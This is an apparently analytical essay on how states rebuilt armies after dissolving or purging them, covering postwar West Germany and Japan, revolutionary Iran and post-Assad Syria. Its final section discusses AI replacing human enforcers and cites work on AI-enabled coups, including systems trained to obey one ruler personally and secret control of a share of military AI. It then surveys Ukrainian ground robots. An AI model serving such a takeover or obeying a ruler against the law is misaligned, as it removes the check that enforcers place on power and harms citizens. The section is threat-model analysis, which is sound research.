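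Diplomacy delayed the plan for almost five years. France proposed a European army that would include German units, but its parliament blocked the project in 1954. West Germany joined NATO in May 1955. The first 101 volunteers received their letters of appointment on 12 November, the date the new armed forces, called the Bundeswehr, count as their founding.

In *Von der Wehrmacht zur Bundeswehr*, a study of the new force's personnel, Molt (2007) thinks the delay wasted valuable people. An army founded in 1950 or 1951 would have had young officers with recent war experience. By 1955 the economy was booming, and many early enthusiasts had withdrawn their applications.

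### Choosing among the applicants

Even so, far more veterans applied than the Bundeswehr could use. By February 1957, 46,696 former officers and 133,961 former NCOs and other soldiers had applied, according to a defense ministry reply to parliament, *Einstellungen in die Bundeswehr* (Deutscher Bundestag, 1957). The ministry wanted only about 11,000 of the officers and 20,000 of the NCOs as career soldiers.

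The Wehrmacht had about 500,000 officers in 1944, so roughly one in eleven applied. Many of the others were dead, lived outside West Germany or had been reservists with civilian careers to return to. By contrast, the ministry said that most surviving career soldiers had volunteered.

Molt reports that only a third of the former soldiers who had applied by the end of 1956 were still fit for service. He also gives a lower count of applications from former officers and officer candidates, 37,082. The recruiters judged 18,770 of these applicants suitable and had hired about half of them by 1957.

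Parliament created an independent committee to screen candidates for the rank of colonel and above. Its 38 members included former generals and survivors of the resistance to Hitler. They judged character, politics and intellect, and left the ministry to judge military ability. Candidates had to respect the decision of conscience made by the officers who tried to kill Hitler on 20 July 1944. The ministry could hire only candidates the committee had approved, and the committee never gave reasons for its decisions.

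The defense ministry submitted 553 candidates, according to the committee's final report, *Tätigkeitsbericht des Personalgutachterausschusses für die Streitkräfte* (Deutscher Bundestag, 1957). The committee approved 470 (85 percent) and rejected 51, and the other 32 applications were withdrawn. Those approved included 61 former generals and admirals and 321 former colonels and naval captains. The committee also approved 30 of 47 officers from the border guard.

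The ministry's recruiters examined everyone from lieutenant colonel down, so most officers never faced this committee. The committee took two years to deal with 600 cases, and at that pace it would have needed about 45 years to screen every veteran officer the Bundeswehr eventually hired. It wrote guidelines for the recruiters. It also wanted two respected citizens on every recruiting panel, but the ministry refused. The committee complained, too, that recruiters had admitted many former members of the Waffen-SS, the Nazi Party's army, without the separate check the guidelines required.

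The Bundeswehr had taken on 13,438 officers with war service by 1963, 61 percent of them in 1955 and 1956. Its 2024 guidance on military tradition, *Ergaenzende Hinweise Traditionserlass*, puts the total number of former Wehrmacht soldiers it took on at about 40,000. That leaves roughly 26,600 NCOs and other soldiers.

Only 44 of the roughly 2,800 Wehrmacht generals and admirals who survived the fighting were serving in the Bundeswehr in 1957, according to Chemins de mémoire's *Wehrmacht veterans in post-war Germany*. That is less than 2 percent, but a new army needs few generals and cannot train them quickly. Adenauer reportedly said he didn't think NATO would accept 18-year-old generals. The two most senior, Hans Speidel and Adolf Heusinger, were both 58 by the end of 1955. Heusinger had run the army's operations department during the war, and Speidel had been Erwin Rommel's chief of staff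 in Normandy.

### What eleven years did to each rank

Under rules issued in June 1956, the ministry would normally take back battalion commanders only up to the age of 45. A major who was 35 in 1945 would just have met that limit in 1955. By late 1956 he would have needed a regimental command or a desk job, and by 1965, at 55, he would have been at or near retirement.

The next table applies the same arithmetic to other posts, using age limits from Molt. The last two columns show the oldest an eligible person could have been in 1945, first for the actual recall and then for a recall ten years later.

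| Post | Age limit | Oldest in 1945, recalled in 1956 | Oldest in 1945, recalled in 1966 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squad leader (NCO) | 33 | 22 | 12 |
| Platoon leader (senior NCO) | 42 | 31 | 21 |
| Platoon leader (lieutenant) | 35 | 24 | 14 |
| Company commander | 40 | 29 | 19 |
| Battalion commander | 45 | 34 | 24 |
| Regimental commander | 50 | 39 | 29 |

After eleven years, officers from the middle of the corps could still serve, mostly one level of command higher. A lieutenant who was 23 in 1945 was the right age to command a company in 1956, and a captain who had been 30 could take a battalion. They had missed the peacetime years that would have prepared them for these jobs, but many had done similar work in the war. Molt notes that officers commissioned during the war were good at fighting but often lacked a grounding in tactics and in how to train recruits. The older officers had trained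 recruits before 1939, which helped them build new units.

A gap of 21 years, until 1966, would have left far less wartime experience to draw on. Nobody young enough to lead a platoon as a lieutenant in 1966 could have served as an officer in the war. The oldest eligible battalion commanders would have been 24 when the war ended, so few of them would have led anything larger than a company. The ministry could have raised the age limits, as it did for pilots and for staff and support posts, but it would then have had older commanders in the field.

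Even the shorter gap left the Bundeswehr with enough majors and colonels but too few young platoon leaders and company commanders. The youngest wartime officers, born in 1925, were about 31 in 1956. Germans born between about 1928 and mid-1937 had never served, and officials called them the "white" cohorts. For some of these birth years, the Bundeswehr lacked up to 80 percent of the officers it needed. In early 1957 its first lieutenants averaged about 35, when the ministry considered 28 or 29 normal, and its captains averaged 40 or 41 instead of 37 or 38. Hiring older men at a lower rank would have made the imbalance worse, and the ministry generally ruled it out.

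Junior officers were the easiest to replace. The Bundeswehr gave recruits from the white cohorts a shortened 18-month course and promoted them faster than usual. Its first new lieutenants received their commissions in June 1957, after 17 months, but all of them had begun officer training in the last years of the war.

The veterans stayed long enough for the newcomers to gain experience. If a new lieutenant took about 16 years to be ready to command a battalion, as on the American timetable, one commissioned in 1957 would have been ready in 1973. Most of the officers recalled in 1955 and 1956 had reached the age limit by 1972, according to Molt, but younger veterans served into the 1980s. If West Germany had recalled the veterans ten years later, nearly all of them would have retired well before new officers could replace them.

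### Twelve divisions, several years late

West German planners in 1955 and 1956 expected to have twelve fully equipped divisions by 1 January 1959. They meant to set up all twelve headquarters at once and then fill in the units under them. NATO and the government wanted some usable units sooner, so by early 1957 the ministry had decided to begin with seven divisions. This almost halved the immediate need for officers and NCOs, and the army turned away many veterans it had already found suitable.

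The army now formed whole battalions, trained them for six to twelve months and split each one to start another. This kept the army growing but constantly broke up teams and forced families to move. The army was also short of barracks, weapons, clothing and instructors. Many of the Wehrmacht's schools, including those for infantry and artillery, had been in what was now East Germany.

By the end of 1959 the army had eleven divisions and about 148,000 people, according to the Bundeswehr's *The History of the German Army*. That is at most about 13,500 per division, while the original design allowed for up to 28,000. The army had by then moved to smaller divisions, partly because of the threat from nuclear weapons, so the shortfall was not all due to a lack of people. The twelfth division came under NATO command only in 1965. According to the Bundeswehr, the armed forces as a whole did not reach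 the 500,000 proposed at Himmerod until the end of the 1960s.

In West Germany, unlike in Iraq, the number of former officers was therefore not the main limit on growth.

### Japan's police reserve

Japan's army and navy ministries closed at the end of November 1945, and demobilization offices took over bringing home and releasing millions of servicemen. In 1946 the American-led occupation barred career officers from public posts. About 167,000 of the roughly 210,000 people it purged were military men.

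When the Korean War began, the United States sent most of its troops in Japan to Korea. On 8 July 1950 General Douglas MacArthur, who headed the occupation, authorized Prime Minister Shigeru Yoshida to create a National Police Reserve of 75,000 men. About 382,000 people applied. The first recruits arrived on 23 August, and by mid-October the reserve was almost full.

Around half the recruits had served in the old forces, but career officers remained barred. MacArthur's intelligence chief, Charles Willoughby, wanted the reserve to be led by a group of former staff officers under Takushiro Hattori, who had headed the army's operations section. Yoshida and some American officials objected, and MacArthur turned Hattori down. The command went to Keizo Hayashi, a civilian official, and many of the senior officers under him came from the police and civil service.

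The new force could therefore drill soldiers long before it could direct large units. Frank Kowalski, an American colonel who helped set it up, describes in his memoir *An Inoffensive Rearmament* how Americans ran the training camps while Japanese leaders learned to command. In April 1951 the United States sent two National Guard divisions to help protect Japan, even though the reserve had reached 75,000 men six months earlier. Inexperienced officers were only part of the problem, because the reserve also lacked heavy weapons.

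The ban on career officers ended in stages. In June 1951 the reserve took in about 245 graduates of the last wartime classes of the military and naval academies. About 400 more experienced officers followed that autumn, many of them former majors and lieutenant colonels, and around ten former colonels joined in 1952. A major who was 35 in 1945 was only 41 in 1951, so age was much less of a problem than in West Germany.

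The reserve became the National Safety Force in October 1952, with an authorized strength of 110,000, and the Ground Self-Defense Force on 1 July 1954, with 130,000. By then Japanese staffs commanded their own large formations, and American troops were handing over the defense of Hokkaido, the northern island closest to the Soviet Union. The returning officers probably helped, since they had the staff training that the policemen lacked. But the force also had tanks, artillery and three more years of practice by then, and it never fought before or after they returned, so its progress cannot show how much they contributed.

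Japan's minesweepers suggest the value of continuity, though only for a narrow task. The Allies needed wartime mines cleared, so they kept Japanese crews and some former naval officers at work after 1945. Because this work had never stopped, the crews were ready to clear mines for the American landing at Wonsan, Korea, in October 1950, while the police reserve was still filling its camps.

### What made the recalls possible

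The Second World War had produced far more officers than the new forces needed. West Germany wanted 11,000, about 2 percent of the number the Wehrmacht had in 1944. It could lose most of its former officers to death, age, politics and better jobs and still reject applicants. A country that dissolved a peacetime army and later wanted one of the same size would not have this surplus.

Both states could also find the people they wanted. In West Germany the planning office began registering former soldiers in 1950 and 1951. A 1951 law gave former career soldiers pensions and other benefits, and veterans formed about 1,000 organizations. Molt finds that old comradeships often decided who joined. In Japan the demobilization offices kept service records and employed former officers who knew their colleagues. Neither country's records were complete, but recruiters who could ask members of a man's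 old regiment about him did not have to rely on those records.

The United States supplied weapons and instructors, which made up for the loss of equipment and schools, but the veterans had to learn to use unfamiliar weapons. At Andernach, where the German army trained its first 1,500 volunteers, American teams taught them to use American rifles, mortars and tanks, though at first the camp had only one tank.

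American protection mattered even more than the equipment. Fear of the Soviet Union gave both countries' governments and former enemies a reason to accept rearmament, but American troops protected the two countries from attack while they rebuilt. They therefore had time to spend months screening a colonel or training a battalion and then splitting it. Many veterans were also willing to serve, even though conditions at Andernach were poor and the pay was modest by civilian standards. Volunteers could leave during their trial period, but few did. Molt attributes this partly to the prestige of the profession and a dislike of the civilian jobs they had taken after the war.

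### Old loyalties and myths

Critics objected that former officers would bring back the outlook of the armies that had served Hitler and imperial Japan. The German evidence partly supports this objection. Erich von Manstein, a field marshal, published a bestselling memoir in 1955 that cleared the generals of blame for the defeat and for war crimes, and he advised the defense ministry while it was creating the Bundeswehr. Molt writes that the first troops at Andernach still behaved much like the old Wehrmacht. The independent committee had no say over individual officers below colonel, so screening could not have kept out everyone with such views.

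The usual defence of employing these officers is that they obeyed elected governments. The historian Sönke Neitzel told DW's *Germany's Bundeswehr* (2025) that the Wehrmacht generation "served the Republic loyally" and that the Bundeswehr never threatened democracy. The officers also served in new institutions, in which a civilian minister held command and soldiers kept most of their rights as "citizens in uniform". Abenheim, in *The Citizen in Uniform*, finds that the founders thought less about nuclear war than about the army's past conflicts with German liberals and social democrats.

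A dispute in 1966 tested this arrangement. Heinz Trettner, the highest-ranking officer, resigned because the ministry had not consulted him before letting a trade union work in the barracks. Another general resigned in support, and the head of the air force left because he lacked the authority to deal with a series of fighter crashes. All three were Wehrmacht veterans who gave up their posts in protest because they thought civilian officials had too much power over soldiers. A parliamentary committee investigated the dispute.

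East Germany accepted much less of this risk. Its new army took on four former Wehrmacht generals in 1956 and had removed all of them by 1958. It could rely on the Soviet Union for advice, as West Germany relied on the United States, which suggests that a foreign patron can replace some of the old generals. This is weaker evidence about majors and captains, whom an army needs in much larger numbers.

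In Japan, civilian officials kept tight control of the new forces, and a defense academy under a liberal scholar, Tomoo Maki, began training new officers in 1953. Even so, Minoru Genda, who had helped plan the attack on Pearl Harbor, became head of the air force in 1959. In 2008 the government dismissed a later head, Toshio Tamogami, for an essay denying that Japan had been an aggressor in the war. Tamogami was born in 1948, so myths about the war outlasted the officers who had fought in it. The record in both countries is much stronger evidence against the fear of disloyalty than against the complaint about myths.

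### From decision to usable force

The table counts from West Germany's entry into NATO in May 1955 and from MacArthur's letter of July 1950.

| Milestone | West Germany | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| First soldiers in training | 8 months | 7 weeks |
| First units available for defense | about 2 years | about 3 months, lightly armed |
| Large force able to share the defense of the country | about 4½ years | about 4 years |
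| Later milestone | 10 years, twelfth division under NATO command | 7½ years, American ground combat troops gone |

The first units were weaker than these dates suggest. West Germany assigned some to NATO in 1957, but Molt says they would not have stood up to a serious military assessment. Japan's reserve was useful against riots long before it could have resisted an invasion. Both countries therefore took four to five years to build a usable army, with experienced officers and the protection of American troops. West Germany took about nine years if counted from the Himmerod meeting of 1950.

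## Rebuilding around a new armed movement: Iran and Syria

West Germany and Japan rebuilt their forces with former officers their governments were willing to trust. The rulers who took over Iran in 1979 and Syria in 2024 distrusted the old officers and had armed followers of their own. Iran's new leaders kept the army, purged it and built a second force beside it. Syria's dissolved the army and formed a new one from rebel groups. Both governments had armed men on the streets immediately, but Iran took about three years to launch successful large offensives, and in late 2026 Syria's government was still struggling to control some of its own commanders.

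### Purging the Shah's officers

The Shah, Iran's monarch, left the country on 16 January 1979, and his generals ordered their troops back to barracks on 11 February. By July an estimated 250,000 people, about 60 percent of the armed forces, had deserted. Left-wing revolutionaries wanted the new government to abolish what remained and create a "people's army" without ranks. The Imperial Guard disappeared, but Ayatollah Ruhollah Khomeini, the cleric who had led the revolution, kept the army, navy and air force.

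Iran's revolutionary courts began with the generals, having four shot on 15 February 1979 and as many as 27 more by May. By the end of the year, all 14 of the army's division commanders and all eight commanders of its independent brigades had lost their posts. The authorities forced most of the purged officers to retire, some without pensions.

The new government found replacements quickly, partly because the Shah had also purged the military. Rose (1984), in *The Post-Revolutionary Purge of Iran's Armed Forces*, lists colonels who took command of five divisions within two weeks of the monarchy's fall. The Shah had dismissed or imprisoned most of the senior officers whom the revolutionaries recruited first. A new ruler may therefore also be able to recall people whom the previous ruler removed.

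A wider purge began that autumn. Mostafa Chamran, the defense minister, had at first thought that the Revolutionary Guards, a new force loyal to Khomeini, could replace the army, but a Kurdish revolt changed his mind. "We will never be able to survive without a strong army," he told reporters on 1 October, according to *McNair Paper 48 Chapter 5*, a 1996 American military history from the Institute for National Strategic Studies. He still wanted to remove officers whose beliefs did not suit an Islamic republic. By September 1980 the purges had removed some 12,000 people from their jobs, most of them officers.

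The air force suffered late, when in July 1980 the authorities uncovered a plot by air force and army officers to bomb Khomeini's home. They arrested more than 300 military personnel, including pilots, and executed dozens. On 8 September Khomeini ordered an end to arbitrary arrests in the armed forces, and Iraq invaded two weeks later.

Accounts differ on how badly the purges damaged the officer corps. One estimate, based on Iranian newspapers and exiles' lists of names, is that about 17,000 officers had gone by early 1986. That was about 45 percent of the Shah's officer corps, including 68 percent of its majors, lieutenant colonels and colonels. These percentages overstate the loss at the time of the invasion, because roughly half of the dismissals came later, when the clerics turned on leftists and supporters of Abolhassan Bani-Sadr, the president they deposed in 1981.

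Rose argues that the purge was limited and that other causes explain the army's decline. The numbers partly support him, since about twenty people deserted for every one the authorities had purged by September 1980. But most deserters were easier to replace than a colonel. The police and the gendarmerie (rural police) lost the most people, while the navy lost the fewest, partly because its commander protected his officers from the radicals.

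### Iran's armed forces when Iraq invaded

American officials thought Iran had little military capability left. The Institute for National Strategic Studies records that in November 1979 the Pentagon called Iran's armed services "no longer an effective military force" because poor maintenance and a lack of spare parts had grounded the air force and kept the navy in port. The Bureau of Intelligence and Research's *Iran* (1980), a State Department analysis written four weeks before the invasion, found that the purges had left few if any competent administrators in the armed forces. On 1 September, the CIA's *Iran* (1980) reported growing unrest among senior officers.

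These assessments were too pessimistic about the air force. Iraq invaded on 22 September 1980, and the next day Iran sent more than a hundred aircraft to bomb Iraqi targets. The ground forces did worse, losing the port of Khorramshahr after about a month and suffering heavy losses in a failed armored counterattack in January 1981. The purges were only one reason. The United States had stopped selling Iran spare parts after students seized the American embassy in November 1979, and the foreign technicians who had maintained much of the equipment had left.

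Iraq's invasion in 1980 forced Iran's government to take back people it had driven out. It recalled retired officers, and in 1981 and 1982 it brought back pilots, some of them from prison, to fly in the war. By the summer of 1983, about 3,000 retired officers were reportedly back in service, equal to a quarter of the 12,000 people dismissed before the war, though not everyone recalled had been purged. Most of the returning officers had never been deeply loyal to the Shah. Some came back out of patriotism, and others because they were unemployed and had families to support.

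There is also some evidence that the government asked officials of SAVAK, the Shah's secret police, to return shortly before it moved against Iran's left-wing groups, because they knew those groups well. If so, even rulers with thousands of armed followers could not quickly reproduce what the old secret police knew.

The pilots and staff officers could return to work because the institutions that employed them still existed. The officers' college, the staff college and the pilot training college had stayed open, although their standards had fallen. The air force still had bases, aircraft and some ground crews. The government promoted junior men to posts that recalled officers did not fill, and some captains and even lieutenants quickly became colonels in command of bases.

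### The growth of the Revolutionary Guards

Khomeini formally established the Guards on 5 May 1979 by combining some of the militias that had formed around clerics, politicians and neighborhood committees during the revolution. The Guards often recruited whole families or clans, who then served together. From 1979 to 1981 their numbers doubled roughly every seven months.

| Date | Members | What they could do |
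|---|---|---|
| May 1979 | about 4,000 | Guard buildings and arrest opponents |
| End of 1979 | 10,000 | Fight Kurdish rebels with the army's support |
| Mid-1980 | 25,000 | Operate in many of the major cities |
| 1981 | 50,000 | Fight as infantry beside the army |
| 1983 | 150,000 | Field infantry divisions and small naval and air units |
| 1986 | 350,000 | Field armored units and run their own arms factories |

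Iran's Revolutionary Guards had enthusiasm before they had skill. During the Kurdish revolt of 1979, one group of Guards ignored the army's advice to stay in barracks, and Kurdish rebels ambushed the group and wiped it out. In MERIP's *Interview with Revolutionary Guard Commander* (March 1980), a Guard leader said his force could "mobilize the entire population in two or three days". He also complained that senior officers from the Shah's time still ran the army, though he expected the two forces to fight side by side if the United States attacked. When Iraq invaded six months later, the Guards mobilized only tens of thousands of people at first, and they needed the army's pilots and gunners.

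The Revolutionary Guards, who were supposed to replace the Shah's army, also depended on it for much of their training. Palestinian fighters had trained the first Guards, but most left after a few months, and by August 1980 the regular army had taken over.

By January 1981, two years after the Shah left, the regular army could attack with an armored division, but it could not win alone. The army and the Guards succeeded when they attacked together, breaking the siege of Abadan in September 1981, 31 months after the revolution, and retaking large parts of Khuzestan province in March 1982. By then, less than three years after Khomeini had established them, the Guards could provide infantry for a major offensive, but they still depended on the army for most of their artillery, helicopters and air support.

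Control over the Guards took longer to establish. Many early units answered to the cleric or politician who paid them. In March 1982, Khomeini banned members from joining political parties. That December he issued a decree against the worst abuses of civilians, after which the leadership expelled "irresponsible and disorderly" Guards. In Isfahan, Guards loyal to two rival ayatollahs feuded, often violently, until March 1985, almost six years after the decree that founded the Guards.

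### Dissolving Assad's army

Bashar al-Assad fled Syria in December 2024 as rebels entered Damascus. Hay'at Tahrir al-Sham (HTS), an Islamist group that had governed the province of Idlib, led the offensive and put its own administrators in charge of the ministries. At a "Victory Conference" on 29 January 2025, rebel commanders pledged allegiance to its leader, Ahmad al-Sharaa, as interim president. The new authorities announced that they had dissolved the old army, the security agencies and the Baath Party, which had ruled Syria since 1963. The rebel groups were also supposed to disband. XCEPT's *Syria's New Rulers Are Working To Unify Military Power* recounts that al-Sharaa also abolished the smaller parties tied to Assad's government.

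As in Iraq, the army had collapsed before the government abolished it. The rebels had promised conscripts an amnesty the day after Assad fled, and they opened centers where former soldiers handed in weapons and received temporary identity papers. Ynet, an Israeli news site, reported in 2025 that former Assad loyalists were welcome to join the new army. In practice, the ministry preferred officers who had deserted Assad during the war. Some received promotions and leadership posts, according to Al-Mustafa's *Toward a Unified National Army*, but rebel commanders took charge of most divisions, with ranks granted outside the normal rules.

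Some of Assad's former soldiers took up arms again. In March 2025 loyalist fighters attacked the new security forces on the coast, where many Alawites live. Assad and many of his former officers belong to this religious minority. Government forces and their allies then killed hundreds of people there, most of them Alawite civilians. As in Iraq, trained men with no place in the new order attacked it. The killings also showed how little control the new government had over its own side.

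### Factions in army uniform

The merger looked quick. On 17 May 2025, five months after Assad fell, the Defense Ministry announced the "full integration of military units into an institutional framework" and gave the remaining small groups ten days to join, Ynet reported. Ali writes in *تعدُّد الولاءات وغياب العقيدة* ("Multiple Loyalties and the Absence of Doctrine") that the ministry had met the leaders of more than 130 armed groups. The article appeared in *Al-Akhbar*, a Lebanese newspaper hostile to the new government. Khaddour (2026), in *An Army of "Sons of the Regions"*, counts twenty active divisions with fighters from over sixty factions. Both counts of armed groups could be right, because many of the groups at the meetings were probably small or already belonged to a larger faction.

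*The New Syrian Army* (2025), by the Alma Research and Education Center, an Israeli institute critical of Damascus, found no verified figure for the army's size, though Syrian reports mentioned a target of about 300,000. Recruitment was uncoordinated, so some units had many more men than others.

Most groups joined the army intact. The 62nd Division, for example, grew out of a Turkish-backed militia under Mohammed al-Jassem, better known as Abu Amsha. He drove a tractor before the war and had no formal military background, according to Long War Journal's *Profiles of commanders in the new Syrian army’s regional divisions* (2025). As a brigadier general, he gave several brigade-level posts to relatives. Syria Revisited, a blog that follows the country's armed groups, reported in the spring of 2025 that Turkish-backed factions like his still received Turkish salaries and earned money from crime,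 so the ministry could not control them by withholding pay.

Khaddour sees this as a sign of weak control over commanders, not just a delay in paperwork. Under Assad, divisional commanders also ran their areas as private fiefs, but officers of the Military Intelligence Directorate watched them and reported to Damascus. The new government abolished that system and has nothing equivalent. Even after dismissing an officer on paper, it may have to negotiate his departure.

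Taking in whole groups kept experienced teams together and prevented fighting among the victors, but it also brought the groups' habits into the army. The Institute for the Study of War's *The New Syrian Army Order of Battle* criticizes the government for including militias led by known war criminals. *Syrian transitional government security forces*, a report by the European Union's asylum agency, says al-Sharaa had only "relatively limited" control over four former Turkish-backed groups, including Abu Amsha's. Groups like these took part in the killings on the coast.

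The government had begun to recruit more strictly by late 2025. The Syrian Network for Human Rights, cited by the EUAA, linked government forces to the killing of 16 civilians between October 2025 and March 2026. That is far fewer than in March 2025, but six quieter months do not show how the same units would behave in another uprising.

### The commanders removed in August 2026

In August 2026, about twenty months after Assad's fall, the government moved against three of the best-known commanders. *Syria removes three civil war-era commanders in army shake-up* (Bigot, 2026) notes that all three were under American sanctions. L'Orient Today's *In Syria, the purge of three former warlords illustrates Damascus's tightening control* reports that Abu Amsha lost the 62nd Division and received administrative duties; Saif Boulad, who led the 76th, resigned rather than accept a similar job; and Abu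 Hatem Shaqra left the 86th for a Defense Ministry post without troops. The three men had led three of the four groups that the EUAA had singled out.

Abu Amsha became deputy commander of a corps, a formation of four divisions, which looked like a promotion but took away his own troops. Alhurra's *Syria Reshuffles Military Leadership as a Controversial Commander Takes Center Stage* quotes the head of the Syrian Observatory for Human Rights, a monitoring group, who says that Damascus used a military alert as a pretext to summon Abu Amsha and sent forces to take over his division while he was away. A Defense Ministry source told Alhurra, which is American-funded, that there had been no dispute.

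If the Observatory is right, the government had to plan a general's transfer almost like an operation against an enemy. But it succeeded without a reported battle, which is evidence that the central government had grown stronger since early 2025, when such commanders could make demands of the ministry.

The three commanders' networks may outlast their commands. In September, *Syria's New Army* (2026), in the Saudi-owned newspaper Asharq Al-Awsat, said the hardest phase yet was the effort to break up factions that had kept their leaders, local loyalties and sources of money. The government has also grouped the divisions into five regional corps. All five corps commanders are veterans of jihadist groups, mostly HTS, according to *The Syrian Army Reorganization* by the Alma Research and Education Center. The Israeli institute presents this as proof that little has changed. The appointments also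 place men al-Sharaa has reason to trust above commanders he does not, much as Khomeini did with clerics and Guards.

### Kurdish brigades

The Syrian Democratic Forces (SDF), the Kurdish-led army that controlled the northeast, did not pledge allegiance at the Victory Conference. The SDF signed an agreement to join the state in March 2025, but the two sides disagreed about how. Damascus wanted to accept SDF fighters individually and scatter them among its units, while the SDF wanted to stay together.

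In January 2026 government forces attacked the SDF, whose Arab allies abandoned it. Though now in a stronger position, the government still compromised in a deal of 30 January, under which three SDF brigades would form a new division and a fourth, from Kobani, would join a division in Aleppo province. According to EUAA's *Security institutions*, the authorities announced the official integration of four brigades in early May, 14 months after the original agreement. In August the newsletter Syria Weekly (2026) relayed a report that 70 percent of the wider integration was complete.

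Ali warns that other regions will now demand the same terms, especially Suwayda, where a Druze militia holds much of the province. Khaddour thinks the government is dividing the SDF into smaller parts that it can absorb gradually. The arrangement helps rebuild an army by keeping men who have fought together for years under officers they know, an advantage Iraq lost in 2003. But those officers might one day order their men to fight the government.

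### Pilots, technicians and Turkish trainers

Rebel groups had plenty of infantry but few people who could fly jets or run an air defense network. They also inherited little working equipment because Israeli strikes on depots and bases soon after Assad's fall damaged what was left, according to Enab Baladi's *Factionalism threatens unification of Syrian army*. A Syrian military spokesman said in June 2025 that the army would phase out conscription and prioritize volunteers with technical skills.

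Turkey agreed in August 2025 to train and advise the new army, and its role has made Syria's recovery a source of dispute with Israel. On 18 August 2026 Israel bombed the Abu al-Duhur air base in the northwest, where it said Turkey was preparing to station troops, radar and air defenses. Turkey and Syria denied planning a permanent deployment, though Syrian officials admitted that a Turkish delegation had recently visited. Mena-Watch's *Armee wird zeigen, wie das neue Syrien wirklich aussieht* (2026), an opinion article sympathetic to Israel, reports that more than 1,000 members of the Syrian air force graduated from its academy in July. A working air force also needs aircraft, mechanics and experienced squadron leaders.

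Iran was in a much better position in 1980 because it had purged its air force but not dissolved it. Syrian officers who deserted Assad early in the war have been away from regular military work for well over a decade. Many can still help run a headquarters or an academy, but a pilot who last flew in 2012 would need extensive retraining and might be too old for a fighter squadron.

### The difference from Iraq

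The Americans who occupied Iraq had no comparable local force. Kurdish fighters had helped them in the north but could hardly have policed Arab cities without provoking resistance, and the largest Shia militia had close ties to Iran. Foreign troops therefore had to keep order while the occupation authorities recruited Iraqis.

| | Iran, from February 1979 | Syria, from December 2024 | Iraq, from May 2003 |
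|---|---|---|---|
| Local force loyal to the new rulers | Revolutionary militias | Rebel factions | None able to police the country |
| People in new units | 25,000 Guards after about 16 months | Factions officially merged after 5 months | 36,000 in a local defense corps after 11 months |
| Large offensives | 31 to 37 months, with the old army's help | 13 months, against a rival losing its allies | About 5 years, with American help |

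The dates for offensives are only loosely comparable, because Iran was fighting a foreign army, Syria a domestic rival and Iraq militias in its own cities. The middle row suggests that movements are not the only organizations that can raise numbers quickly, since the occupation hired Iraqis faster than Khomeini enlarged the Guards. But a third of those Iraqis deserted in the first month of serious fighting, while the Guards kept expanding through years of heavy casualties. The Guards and the Syrian factions began with leaders whom their members already followed and a cause that many of them would risk their lives for, neither of which an employer can buy in a few months.

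The same loyalties make such forces hard to govern. A fighter who joined because of his commander may obey him rather than the ministry, and one who joined to take revenge on an enemy may mistreat civilians from that enemy's community. Iran's leaders spent at least six years curbing rivalries within the Guards, and Syria's leaders began removing their most troublesome commanders only in the second year.

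An armed movement can thus replace an army's soldiers quickly if it can wait for discipline to develop and find technicians elsewhere. A faction without such a movement has to hire strangers, recall people it distrusts or rely on foreign troops, and it cannot easily create a movement in an emergency. HTS and its allies had been at war for more than a decade before they took Damascus, and the Guards grew quickly because a revolution had just armed thousands of Khomeini's supporters.

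## How replacing enforcers with AI differs from disbanding them

Khomeini and al-Sharaa had armed followers of their own, so they did not have to trust the old officers. A ruler who used machines as enforcers might need neither officers nor followers. Instead of abolishing his army, he could let it shrink as machines took over its work. Bringing people back would then be easier than it was in Iraq in some ways and harder in others.

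### Why a ruler might prefer machines

Even dictators need soldiers to carry out their orders and officials to run their governments, and they are in trouble if enough of these people refuse. In Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue that sufficiently advanced AI would end this dependence. They mean AI that outperforms the best human experts in strategy, weapons design and cyberattack, and that can control robots able to do everything a soldier does. A ruler could have such systems trained to obey him personally. Once in power, he could replace even his closest allies.

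Armies will probably be cautious about replacing soldiers with AI. But a war or an arms race could push a government to deploy the systems before anyone had decided whom they should obey when the law and the head of state conflict. A plotter would not need a fully automated army, because past coups have succeeded with a few battalions while the rest of the army stayed out of the way. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson suggested that secret control of 10 percent of the military's AI systems could be enough if the rest did nothing.

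*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion without assuming a coup. It describes two ways in which soldiers, police and intelligence officers restrain a government. They may overthrow it, or let others do so, if it harms the people they come from. They can also refuse particular orders. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* gives the example of several South Korean commanders who did this during a constitutional crisis in 2024. If their owners can control them, AI systems do not build independent power bases or disobey out of conviction. Kulveit and colleagues think this makes them especially attractive to states that value control above other things.

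There is ample historical evidence that rulers depend on their enforcers, such as the collapse of Iraqi divisions in 2014, but the idea that AI can remove this dependence is a forecast.

If the forecast is right, a ruler who governs for years with machines that never refuse orders may adopt policies that few soldiers would enforce. If he later wanted human enforcers back, he would have to change those policies as well as recruit an army. This is conjecture, but it follows closely from the reasons for automating.

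### What machines do in late 2026

The war in Ukraine shows which military jobs machines can already do. So far, ground robots have mostly replaced drivers, porters and stretcher-bearers. Ukrainian ground robots carried out 7,511 supply and evacuation missions in January 2026 and 25,143 in August, according to Defense Ministry counts in *Ukraine's ground robots are becoming a manpower strategy* (Meanwhile in Ukraine, 2026). *Ukraine's Ground Robots and the Economics of Survival* (Bidochko, 2026) reports that one regiment's robots make up to 90 percent of its deliveries. In the 3rd Assault Brigade, about 95 percent of robot tasks involve supply or evacuation, and 2 percent involve combat.

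People still operate many of these machines. *Armed robots are now battling on Ukraine's front line* (Noone, 2026) recounts how three aerial drones and two armed ground robots killed a squad of five Russian soldiers north of Dobropillya. Human operators controlled all five machines. Robots that drive themselves are newer. *Ukrainian troops scan the route with a laser, build a 3D map* (Mukhina, 2026) describes one that covered almost 20 kilometers while its crew watched for mines and Russian drones. In December, *AI drives Ukrainian ground robots on 17-hour front-line route* (Katola, 2026) reported a longer journey that the manufacturer calls the first of its kind.

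Attacks without soldiers have had mixed results. *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers* (Axe, 2026) reports that Russian drones defeated the robots, which had no infantry with them. Near the town of Lyman, a Ukrainian corps reversed a year of Russian gains in an operation that became famous for its robots. *Armored assaults aren't dead* (Axe, 2026) points out that the robots cleared mines and blew up bunkers, but soldiers still had to ride in and hold the ground. People also did much of the planning. *Vivaldi's secret weapon was the targeting, not the robots* (Zoria, 2026) quotes an officer who said that the corps commander ordered attacks on Russian command posts and communications, and that intelligence staff identified where to strike.

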